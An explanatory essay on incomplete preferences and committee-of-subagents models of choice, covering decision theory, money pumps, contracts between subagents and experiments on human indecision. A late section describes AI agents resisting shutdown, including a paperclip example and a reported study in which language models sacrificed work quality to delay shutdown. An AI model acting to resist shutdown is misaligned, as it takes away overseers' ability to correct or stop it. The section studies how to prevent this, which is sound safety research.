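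Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, credit Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with the precise result, published in 2004. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, but perhaps not completeness. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. This is called a multi-utility representation. Conversely, any such set of functions produces preferences that satisfy the three axioms. The theorem assumes that the possible prizes form a compact space, such as a finite list or all sums of money from $0 to $1 million.

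Hara and colleagues show that preferences satisfying only independence can be represented by a set of coalitions, each made up of utility functions. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another unless all the members of some coalition prefer the other. With three members, any two form a coalition under majority rule, while under unanimity each member alone is a coalition. Adding transitivity and continuity reduces every coalition to a single member, which gives the multi-utility theorem. Adding completeness and continuity instead means that any two coalitions must share a member, as any two pairs out of three do. Majority rule is therefore complete but can produce cycles, while unanimity is transitive but can leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the coalition result to arbitrary sets of prizes.

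Independence can lead a unanimous committee to an odd choice, however. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) gives the example of a consumer who wants apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She wouldn't trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. She can enter a lottery that makes one of these trades for her, each with probability one half, so on average she gains one apple and one orange. If one committee member counts only apples and the other only oranges, both vote for the lottery, although each would veto one of the two trades if it were offered on its own.

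Lederman thinks nobody should prefer a lottery to what she has unless she prefers at least one of its possible results. He keeps this principle and gives up independence. A defender of the committee could reply that each member is taking an ordinary gamble, with an even chance of gaining four or losing two. But the consumer ends up with one definite trade, and she doesn't prefer it to what she had.

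### Bewley's rule for beliefs

Members can also differ over probabilities instead of values. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which the economist Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986, considers someone who has a set of probabilities and prefers one bet to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. The paper derives this rule from the standard axioms with completeness removed. Bewley named the theory after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't.

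These preferences don't determine what to do when the probabilities disagree. Bewley therefore adds a second assumption, inertia, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. He argues that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. Inertia also protects her from money pumps. If she picked at random between options she couldn't compare, a trader might lead her through a series of trades back to her original option, but with less money. With inertia, every unexpected offer she accepts is an improvement under every probability in the set.

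Suppose her probabilities for heads range from 0.4 to 0.6. She will buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads if the price is below 40 cents, and sell one if the price is above 60 cents. Between those prices she does neither. Two people like her will bet with each other only if one person's lowest probability for an event is above the other's highest. Bewley thinks this explains why people who disagree about a decision rarely bet on who is right.

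With only two possible outcomes, the lowest and highest probabilities settle every choice, so a committee of two is enough. With three outcomes, the committee may need infinitely many members. For example, the set of probabilities might be a disc, and for each point on its edge there is some bet that only the member with those probabilities rejects. Leaving out any of these members would change which bets the committee accepts.

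The unanimity rule differs from maximin, which picks the option whose worst score is highest, though people sometimes confuse the two. Suppose the first option gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, and the second gives Alice 3 and Bob 2. Maximin picks the second, because its lower score is 2 and the first option's is 1. Under the unanimity rule, the pair keep whichever option they already have. If they have the first, Bob vetoes the change because he would lose a point, and if they have the second, Alice vetoes it because she would lose two.

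Maximin also requires a common unit for Alice's and Bob's utilities. The vetoes don't, because each member compares only its own scores.

When the members differ only over probabilities, they can use the same unit, but the two rules still give different results. Suppose the musician will lose $100 if the orchestra fails, and her probabilities of failure range from 0.2 to 0.6. Insurance that covers the loss costs $50.

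| | Probability of failure 0.2 | Probability of failure 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result without insurance | −$20 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Expected result with insurance | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |

Under maximin, she should buy it. Under Bewley's rule she stays uninsured, because the insurance is a bad deal if the probability is 0.2. If she already had the insurance and could sell it back for $50, she would keep it.

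### Choices that depend on the past

A committee's final choice can therefore depend on where it began, and an outside observer may not see the history that matters. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, and Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia. Wentworth suggests resolving the apparent inconsistency by treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. No move leads from one to the other, so she needs no preference between them.

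In a market, the hidden part of the state is how the traders' wealth is divided. Take Garrabrant and Kelly from the earlier coin bets, who give heads credences of 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose they each start with $100 and bet $50 against each other, he on heads and she on tails. They then make Kelly bets with the house at even odds:

| First flip | Garrabrant's wealth | Kelly's wealth | Total | Net bet on the next flip |
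|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $150 | $50 | $200 | $10 on tails |
| Tails | $50 | $150 | $200 | $110 on tails |

Only the division of the money has changed, but someone who saw only the pair's total wealth and the odds would think their preferences had changed. They won't agree to change the division back, because whoever won the first bet would veto giving up the $50. As a group, they have no preference between the two divisions.

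Wentworth infers that, in general, no single utility function defined over what an outsider can see describes a market. A commenter searched the economics literature and found no formal proof, though the argument isn't difficult to make informally.

If each hidden state included a person's entire history, she would never return to the same state, so no sequence of choices would count as a cycle and a committee could represent any behaviour. The model rules out some behaviour only if we say in advance which hidden facts may matter, as we can with the traders' wealth.

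### One member against all the others

Majority rule can hand the whole decision to a side that is barely ahead. Unanimity has the opposite fault, because it lets a single member with little evidence block everything. Suppose a committee can bet $10 at even odds, and its three members give heads credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1:

| Credence in heads | Expected gain from betting on heads | Expected gain from betting on tails |
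|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $2 | −$2 |
| 0.7 | $4 | −$4 |
| 0.1 | −$8 | $8 |

Two of the three members favour betting on heads, but their equally weighted average credence in heads is about 0.47, which favours tails. Under proportional control, a person with $100 would make a net bet of about $6.67 on tails. Under the unanimity rule she doesn't bet, because the third member would accept a bet on heads only if it paid a profit of more than $9 for each dollar staked, and the second would accept a bet on tails only if it paid a profit of more than about $2.33 per dollar.

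Refusing may be sensible if all three members have good evidence. But if the first two have studied the coin and the third just dislikes how it looks, the third member's veto is still as strong as it would be with good evidence. Adding 97 more well-informed members with a credence of 0.7 would not change this, and neither would reducing the third member's share of the agent's credence to one in a thousand.

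If the members' credences are fixed, a member that is always wrong can also go on blocking bets indefinitely, because using a veto risks nothing, unlike betting under proportional control.

A member with little support can't force a change on the others, though. If the third member were the only one that wanted to bet, the other two could stop it. The damage a veto can do therefore depends on how bad the status quo is. A person who turns down a good bet keeps her $10, but someone whose subagents can't agree to leave a burning house may lose much more.

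### Admitting members by their evidence

The obvious remedy is to make members qualify for a veto. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold for reliable probability estimates, from the tennis example, could serve as the test. With enough data, we can use a statistical test instead. Suppose the coin has landed heads in six of ten flips. If the third member were right, six or more heads would come up in only about one of every 6,800 sets of ten flips, so we can reasonably exclude that member. The other two then agree to bet on heads.

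But those two members may have been on the committee only by chance. If we admit every credence that fits the data, we must also admit 0.5, because a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten flips about 38% of the time. A member with that credence expects no gain from the bet, so the committee still keeps the status quo. With 60 heads in 100 flips, the committee would accept the bet if it excluded credences that give a result at least that high less than a 5% chance, because a fair coin gives 60 or more heads less than 3% of the time.

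Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, similarly connects his own rule to statistics. For a standard regression model, he constructs sets of prior probabilities whose estimates, after the data come in, have the same properties as an ordinary confidence region. Such regions normally shrink as data accumulate, so a person who uses these sets should become more willing to act as she learns.

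Another approach compares how well the theories for and against a change explain past cases. In *Rational Status Quo*, Gilboa and Wang (2018) describe someone who keeps her current choice as long as the theory that it is best has a higher likelihood than every rival theory. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed cases. In the coin example, six heads in ten flips are about 1,800 times as likely with a credence of 0.6 as with 0.1, so the third member couldn't block the bet. However, a tiny difference in likelihood can again decide the choice.

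Any threshold for admission has a similar problem, because a member just above it gets a full veto and one just below it gets no say. When there is little data, as with the musician's career or a conflict between values, there may be no good way to decide whom to exclude.

### Consulting more members when more is at stake

Perhaps a weakly supported belief should count in some decisions but not in others. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines an urn of black and white balls. Someone has drawn fifteen balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and nine were black. She can bet that the next ball will be black, winning $15 or losing $10. She can also make the same bet with stakes 100,000 times larger, winning $1.5 million or losing $1 million. If she values each dollar equally, both bets are worth taking when the probability of black is above 0.4.

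Under Bewley's rule, she must accept both or neither. Hill thinks she could reasonably accept the small bet and be undecided about the large one. If only 40% of the balls were black, nine or more black draws would come up slightly less than 10% of the time. That may be enough evidence to risk $10 but not $1 million.

In Hill's model, a person has a series of sets of probabilities, one inside another. The innermost set reflects all her beliefs, including hunches, and the outer sets reflect only the beliefs she is more confident about. The higher the stakes, the larger the set whose members must all agree. In a government, this could mean consulting the cabinet about small matters and all elected representatives about large ones. In the coin example, the range might be 0.6–0.7 for a $10 bet and gradually widen to 0.1–0.7 as the stakes rise, so the third member would have a veto only over large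 bets.

Hill has to weaken independence and transitivity to allow this. Any preference a person has must still go in the direction these axioms require, but she may have no preference where they would require one. For example, she may accept a $10 bet whatever else she owns and still be undecided about a thousand such bets together.

If someone offers her the thousand bets one at a time, what she does depends on how she measures stakes, which Hill leaves open. If she measures them by the biggest difference that one more bet could make, every bet is small and she may accept them all. If she measures them by the most she could lose in total, the later bets count as large and she can stop.

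She may also have to choose when there is no status quo to keep. Hill describes two strategies. She can go on hunches, using only the innermost set, as an entrepreneur might. Or she can respect her confidence by using the larger set that the stakes call for, as a doctor might, and then apply another rule such as maximin. But the second strategy can produce a cycle. Suppose her best estimate of an event's probability is 0.6. She uses that estimate when neither option can lose money, and a range of 0.4 to 0.8 when one of them could lose $2,000:

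| Option | If the event occurs | If it doesn't | Expected value at 0.6 | Lowest expected value from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| B | $4,100 | −$2,000 | $1,660 | $440 |
| C | $1,000 | $0 | $600 | $400 |

She chooses A over B and B over C by their lowest expected values. When she chooses between A and C, no loss is possible, so she uses 0.6 and chooses C. Hill shows that she can avoid such cycles by attaching the stakes to each option instead of each pair. C then always scores $600, A $500 and B $440.

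Hill's model makes ill-supported vetoes rarer, but it doesn't make vetoes depend on evidence. The sets represent a person's confidence, and she may be very confident in a hunch. The outermost members also get their vetoes in the most important decisions. If the musician already plays in an orchestra that is close to bankruptcy, a single poorly supported fear about the legal profession could stop her from leaving, even though staying requires no subagent's approval.

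## Whether vetoes waste gains

A unanimity rule keeps a committee from paying for a series of swaps that ends where it began, but it can also keep the committee from profiting from such a series. Suppose the two members who disagreed about pepperoni and mushrooms have a pepperoni pizza. Someone offers them a mushroom pizza plus a dollar for it, and someone else will then give them a pepperoni pizza plus a dollar for the mushroom one. If they accepted both offers, they would have a pepperoni pizza again and two extra dollars. But the pepperoni lover vetoes the first swap, so they never reach the second.

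### A prisoner's dilemma between members

If both members know that both offers are coming, they should agree easily, because each of them prefers the final result. Agreeing is harder if only one offer will come and they don't know which. Suppose they are equally likely to start with pepperoni and get the first offer or to start with mushroom and get the second. If each member vetoes the swap it dislikes, they have an even chance of either pizza. If neither uses its veto, the chances are the same, but they also get a dollar.

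To put numbers on this, suppose each member values its favourite pizza at 10, the other pizza at 0 and the extra dollar at 1. Their expected utilities, with the pepperoni lover's first, are:

| | Mushroom lover keeps its veto | Mushroom lover gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni lover keeps its veto | 5, 5 | 10.5, 0.5 |
| Pepperoni lover gives it up | 0.5, 10.5 | 6, 6 |

The two members face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping its veto, whatever the other does, so both keep their vetoes and get 5, when they could both have had 6 by giving them up.

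The members can escape it if they can make binding promises, or if they will face such choices repeatedly with no known last round. They can also escape it if they reason so similarly that each can expect the other to make the same choice, or if each can inspect the other's reasoning before deciding. Two parts of one person may meet these last two conditions more easily than two strangers.

Some people would rather forgo such gains. One critic imagines a childless man who has no preference among the children he might have. Once he has children, he would refuse half a cent to rewind time and have different ones. He would also refuse to take a pill in advance that would make him willing to accept the offer. The argument for giving up vetoes therefore applies only if the members care about what they end up with and not about how they got there.

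### Signing a contract

Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with a committee that never trades in either direction between two pizzas. He later changed his mind. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee has a reason to give up some of its vetoes. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
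|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times in a row, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer it. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

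Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. Together they would then rank all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether both gain depends on which offers come. Suppose they will get a single offer, with a 25% chance that it lets them swap mushroom for anchovy and a 75% chance that it lets them swap anchovy for pepperoni. David would then be three times as likely as John to have to make his concession, and he would be worse off than without the contract.

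Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. In this case, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
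| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy the same as it was with both vetoes and only replaces a 25% chance of mushroom with a 25% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. Any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 would also leave both better off, so they still have to bargain over the exact figure.

The same method works for other offers. Anchovy becomes more likely as John's probability of giving up his veto rises, and less likely as David's does. Some combination of the two probabilities therefore keeps the chance of anchovy the same while making pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely.

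### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of those two. Here the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. The two legal jobs and the orchestra in the small-improvement test fit the same pattern.

If an agent's preferences are transitive and not strongly incomplete, some utility function represents them. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it has no preference between X and Z either, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. The options therefore fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group, but has one between any two options from different groups. For any two groups, these preferences all point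 the same way. If the agent preferred X to Y but preferred some Y′ from Y's group to X, then by transitivity it would prefer Y′ to Y, which is impossible because they are in the same group. We can therefore rank the groups and give each one a number as its utility.

Wentworth and Lorell infer that only preferences with a utility function are stable, because an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a contract that improves on them and has a reason to keep looking until they are no longer strongly incomplete. They also argue that if the traders in a market don't jointly act like one utility maximiser, someone could charge for arranging contracts between them.

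A commenter pointed out that the randomised contract can still waste a sure gain. If John and David get both offers in turn, they complete the move from mushroom to pepperoni only when David's draw requires it, which is one time in three. The reply was that the argument requires only a contract that is better than keeping the vetoes, not the best one available.

### What the members foresee

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, since they judge each offer only by whether the new pizza is better than the current one. It would be odd for two people to behave this way, but the combination could arise if a designer or natural selection shaped a short-sighted trader in advance.

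If John and David also looked ahead while trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they might later trade it for. If many vegetarians wanted to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza would be valuable. It would lose that value as time ran out, or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. A fixed ranking of pizzas would therefore go out of date, so they would need to agree on a policy for different circumstances.

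When John and David know exactly which offers are coming, they don't need a contract over rankings. Suppose they have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John will accept the first swap if he trusts David to accept the second. David's promise to do so is enough, and it doesn't require them to rank anchovy against anything on other occasions.

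Members who expect different offers may find no contract they can both accept. Suppose John thinks there is a 75% chance that the single offer will be anchovy for mushroom, while David thinks there is a 75% chance that it will be pepperoni for anchovy. Each expects to be the one who concedes. John will sign only if David is more than 1.5 times as likely as John to give up his veto, and David will sign only if he is less than two thirds as likely. (With the opposite beliefs they would both sign eagerly, but their agreement would then rest on contradictory expectations, like the musician's two reasons for accepting the long contract.)

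Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. For example, David could make John a payment worth 1.5 to each of them if the first offer comes, and John could pay David the same if the second comes. Each would then gain 0.5 from giving up the vetoes whichever offer arrived, so their different expectations wouldn't matter. This works for two people with money, but a person's wish for security can't easily compensate her wish to make music.

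### Planning ahead without complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from how John and David use their vetoes, not from the gaps in their preferences. They follow what he calls a myopic veto rule, under which they turn down an offer if any member ranks it below the current option. A different rule can avoid the loss without filling the gaps.

His alternative, which he calls Caprice after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for sets of probabilities, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It then picks freely among the rest.

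Consider the known sequence again, in which John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. They have three plans:

1. **Keep the mushroom pizza.** David gets 1 and John gets 2.
2. **Swap once and keep the anchovy pizza.** David gets 3 and John gets 1.
3. **Swap twice and end with pepperoni.** David gets 2 and John gets 3.

Under the veto rule, John blocks the first swap and they keep the mushroom pizza. Under Caprice, they rule out keeping the mushroom pizza because both of them do better with pepperoni. They have to make the first swap, after which they may keep the anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and they still have no preference between those two.

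Philosophers such as Gustafsson use the reverse sequence as a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose the pair have pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom. If they choose freely whenever they lack a preference, they may make both swaps and end up with a pizza they both like less than the pepperoni. Making or refusing either swap is consistent with their preferences, so the pump might work but isn't guaranteed to.

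| Sequence of offers | Choosing freely at each step | Veto rule | Caprice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, then anchovy, then pepperoni | Any of the three | Mushroom | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom | Any of the three | Pepperoni | Pepperoni or anchovy |

Caprice avoids the bad result in both sequences, but it makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Someone who swaps pepperoni for anchovy must then refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom, although she might have accepted that swap if she had never had pepperoni. Gustafsson considers it irrational for a preference to depend on earlier events like this. But this is a weak reason to favour the veto rule, since what a committee with vetoes chooses also depends on where it started.

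Thornley adds that the argument for completing preferences also fails for short-sighted agents. An agent that can see the whole sequence of choices can plan for it, and one that can't won't know that it missed a better pizza, so neither has a reason to change its preferences. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent would have a reason, and even the designer may not gain by settling a choice in advance. Suppose that in half of cases, taking the orchestra job leads to an offer of better-paid legal work, and in the other half, taking the legal job leads to an offer of a better-paid orchestra job. A short-sighted agent that can't tell these cases apart will half the time miss a better-paid version of the job it picks, whether it always picks law, always picks the orchestra, or varies.

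### When the next offer is uncertain

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades will be available later. Thornley's solution is to treat the first swap as a lottery. Suppose there is a 40% chance that John and David will later be offered pepperoni for anchovy, which they would accept. Swapping mushroom for anchovy now then has an expected utility of 2.6 for David and 1.8 for John, compared with 1 and 2 if they keep the mushroom pizza. Neither choice is better for both, so they may keep it. If the chance of the second offer were above one half, John would gain too and they would have to swap.

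Another commenter thought they should make the first swap even at 40%. Swapping would never leave them with a pizza they jointly liked less than mushroom, since they can't rank anchovy against mushroom, and it would sometimes get them pepperoni. If they kept the mushroom pizza, they would regret it whenever the second offer would have come.

Thornley's response is that this principle leads in a circle. Suppose the musician can't rank law against the orchestra, even after a small change in pay. Suppose she also prefers any gamble that never gives her something worse, however a coin lands, and sometimes gives her something better. Then:

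- She prefers the orchestra to a gamble that gives her the orchestra with a pay cut on heads and law with a raise on tails.
- She prefers that gamble to law.
- She prefers law to a gamble that gives her law with a pay cut on heads and the orchestra with a raise on tails.
- She prefers this second gamble to the orchestra.

The commenter later concluded that Caprice amounts to choosing the best policy at the outset and keeping to it. This is much like the resolute choice Garrabrant recommends to the couple choosing a city.

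### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this kind of reply into a set of proofs. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and may follow any that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another of these plans. John and David have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so after they swap pepperoni for anchovy, both keeping the anchovy and swapping again look acceptable. But ending with mushroom was worse from the start than keeping the pepperoni, so the rule excludes the second swap.

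Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. The proof doesn't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of preferences includes a strict one. The result holds for agents that make a fresh plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. It also holds, without that restriction, for agents that reason backwards from the last choice, but these agents need the extra condition about earlier points as well as the ordinary rule of avoiding options worse than another. Petersen assumes that the agent assigns a single probability to each event, so the proofs don't cover Bewley's committees, whose members disagree about probabilities.

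Avoiding bad plans would do little to defend incomplete preferences if the agent gradually came to act as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that when the agent knows what choices it may face, any consistency in its later behaviour comes only from carrying out a plan it picked freely. He imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone the other way.

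Unforeseen choices are harder. Suppose John and David take anchovy over pepperoni, thinking the choice is final, and then learn that they can swap the anchovy for mushroom. They must refuse, although they have no preference between the two. Petersen shows that this effect has limits. If no new options appear, the agent remains free to choose among the options that were acceptable at the start. For cases where new options do appear, he considers preferences that divide options into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. Such an agent always remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes.

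For example, suppose someone ranked legal jobs by salary and orchestra jobs by salary, but never a legal job against an orchestra job. They would always be free to choose between the best-paid job of each kind. Most people, though, would prefer one job to the other if it came with a large enough raise. Their options don't divide into such classes, so this last guarantee doesn't apply to them.

A critic of Petersen's argument says that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Whether this matters depends on what the gaps are for. The musician may be content to choose either career freely and then pursue it single-mindedly. But if a gap is meant to keep an agent from pursuing one option at the expense of the other, it helps little that the agent's first choice was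 free.

Randomised policies give Wentworth and Lorell a further answer. In the example with the 25% and 75% chances, suppose John and David's policy sometimes refuses each of the two swaps. They could become three percentage points more likely to accept anchovy for mushroom, and one point more likely to accept pepperoni for anchovy. The chance of anchovy would stay the same, while pepperoni would become more likely and mushroom less likely. They can improve any policy in this way until it always accepts at least one of the swaps, and an observer would then conclude that they prefer anchovy to mushroom, or pepperoni to anchovy.

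This result doesn't contradict Petersen's proofs. They compare a finite list of plans, and keeping both vetoes is worse only than certain randomised policies. The result also depends on judging the policy before they know which pizza they will have. If they already have the mushroom pizza, and anchovy is the only offer they will ever get, refusing is no worse than accepting. So the case for completing preferences is strongest for an agent that evaluates its policies in advance and can commit to a random draw.

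### Is there anyone to sign the contract?

Even if a committee can represent a person's preferences, she may contain no parties who could bargain. A commenter on the two-swap case pointed out that someone may leave options unranked because she lacks information or time to think. Such a person has no subagents vetoing her choices, and she could accept both swaps and keep the two dollars. Another commenter defended the committee as only a description of how she chooses, but a description can't give her a motive to sign anything.

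It may also be unclear who the parties are, since different committees can make the same choices. If John and David admitted a third member who ranks anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, the committee would still accept the same swaps as before. But the new member would welcome both of the swaps that John and David veto, so if the members had to bargain over a contract, the result might depend on whether the third one was there.

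Given the objection, there is no pressure to bargain, but randomising still brings a gain. A single person who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and can't rank either against anchovy, has a reason to adopt a policy whose only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones. She can see this without thinking of herself as made up of subagents or knowing how much each of them likes anchovy.

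### Why AI researchers took up the question

The dispute matters to AI researchers because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent with complete preferences would be neutral between a short run and a long run only if they were exactly equally good, so any small improvement to the long run would make it prefer that one. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have a preference gap between any two runs of different lengths. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent may have a reason to close the gap.

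In its current form, which Thornley (2025) sets out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it:

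| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent does not resist.

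This is also Thornley's answer to the worry that an agent with a gap in its preferences would sometimes resist shutdown at random. A capable agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so in practice it chooses between lotteries like these, where it does have a preference. He also argues that money pumps give the agent no reason to complete its preferences if developers can train it to make a plan and keep to it, whether or not philosophers would call that rational. In his 2023 exchange with Wentworth, however, he conceded that an agent with no reason to close its gaps may have no reason to preserve them either, which he called a serious limitation.

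The evidence that training can produce such agents is still weak. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) describes tests on four language models, rerun with larger models after the order of the options turned out to have partly driven the earlier results. The training gave the models less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. Researchers then offered them chances to delay shutdown that would lower the quality of their work. In one case, delaying lowered the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown came early and from 9 to 7 if it came late, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 by making late shutdown more likely.

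On the main test, the four models gave something up to delay shutdown in 86% to 98% of their answers after ordinary fine-tuning. After the new training, they still did so in 66% to 93%. The training reduced this behaviour in every model, as intended, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The reduction was larger, at 17 to 27 points, when delaying raised the expected score only slightly.

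## How well subagents describe human indecision

The rules for combining subagents predict how a divided person will behave. If her motives decide by majority, some of her choices should be circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who maximises a single utility function would choose this way only by mistake or through indifference. If each motive has a veto, she should tend to keep whatever she already has. If each belief controls a share of the decision, she should split her money or mix between options.

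### A majority of attributes

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for such circles. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

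X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. A student who picks whoever wins on two of the three attributes will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle like the Condorcet cycle among the musician's desires. Seventeen students (27%) had these circular preferences, and none had the reverse cycle. May concluded that we should expect circular preferences when people judge by several criteria, and that in many economic situations no utility function represents people's preferences even approximately.

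But the students may not have been counting attributes. As a group, they chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. If each student had answered at random, with the group's proportions as the probabilities, about 19 would have made the predicted circular choices and about one would have made the reverse. We therefore can't tell from one round of answers whether a student was following the majority of their criteria or was unsure.

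Researchers can separate the two by asking each question twice. Suppose someone with transitive preferences gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. She will appear to choose in a circle about 16% of the time, but she will give the same circle in both rounds only about 2% of the time. *Risky decision making* applies a model of this kind to three gambles:

- **A:** a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
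- **B:** a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.
- **C:** an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

Many undergraduates choose C over A, even though A is better than B and B is better than C. If they also chose correctly in the two easier comparisons, A over B and B over C, their choices would form a circle. Once the model allowed for errors, very few participants, if any, had truly circular preferences.

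Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger evidence with a different kind of lottery. Suppose each lottery pays one of three equally likely amounts: $2, $4 or $9 for the first, $1, $6 or $8 for the second, and $3, $5 or $7 for the third. If we draw from each independently, the first pays more than the second five times in nine, and so does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. She is in effect taking a majority vote among the nine equally likely pairs of draws. With some lotteries of this kind, circular choices were the most common pattern, even after Butler and Pogrebna allowed for random variation in transitive preferences.

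### Letting people say "I don't know"

The prediction that people will keep what they have is easy to confirm, but the result has more than one explanation. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one for the other. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had, although people who chose freely between the two split almost evenly. Two subagents with vetoes would behave this way, but so would a single agent who minds losing things more than she enjoys gaining them.

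A more direct test lets people say that they can't rank two options. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could prefer either gamble, rank the two equally, or answer "I don't know". To encourage careful answers, the researchers told them that an algorithm would infer their tastes from their answers, leaving out any "I don't know", and choose between two other gambles on their behalf.

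At least once, 39% of subjects said they didn't know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. In a follow-up with 200 new people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. There, 36% said they didn't know when comparing a gamble that paid $14 or an unknown amount with another that paid $14 or a different unknown amount. People also tended to say they didn't know when gambles were very different, and to report indifference when they were similar.

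Another of their checks is less informative. If someone can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble, she shouldn't strictly prefer the reference to an improved version of the first gamble. Of the strict preferences people reported in such cases, 87% favoured the improved gamble, but so did 89% after a report of indifference. The check also leaves out cases where people still couldn't rank the improved gamble, which are the ones that matter for the small-improvement test.

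The gaps in subjects' preferences had more to do with tastes than with beliefs. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact probability, 37% still said it at least once. For these gambles, a committee whose members differ over how much risk to take seems a better model than Bewley's committee, whose members differ over probabilities.

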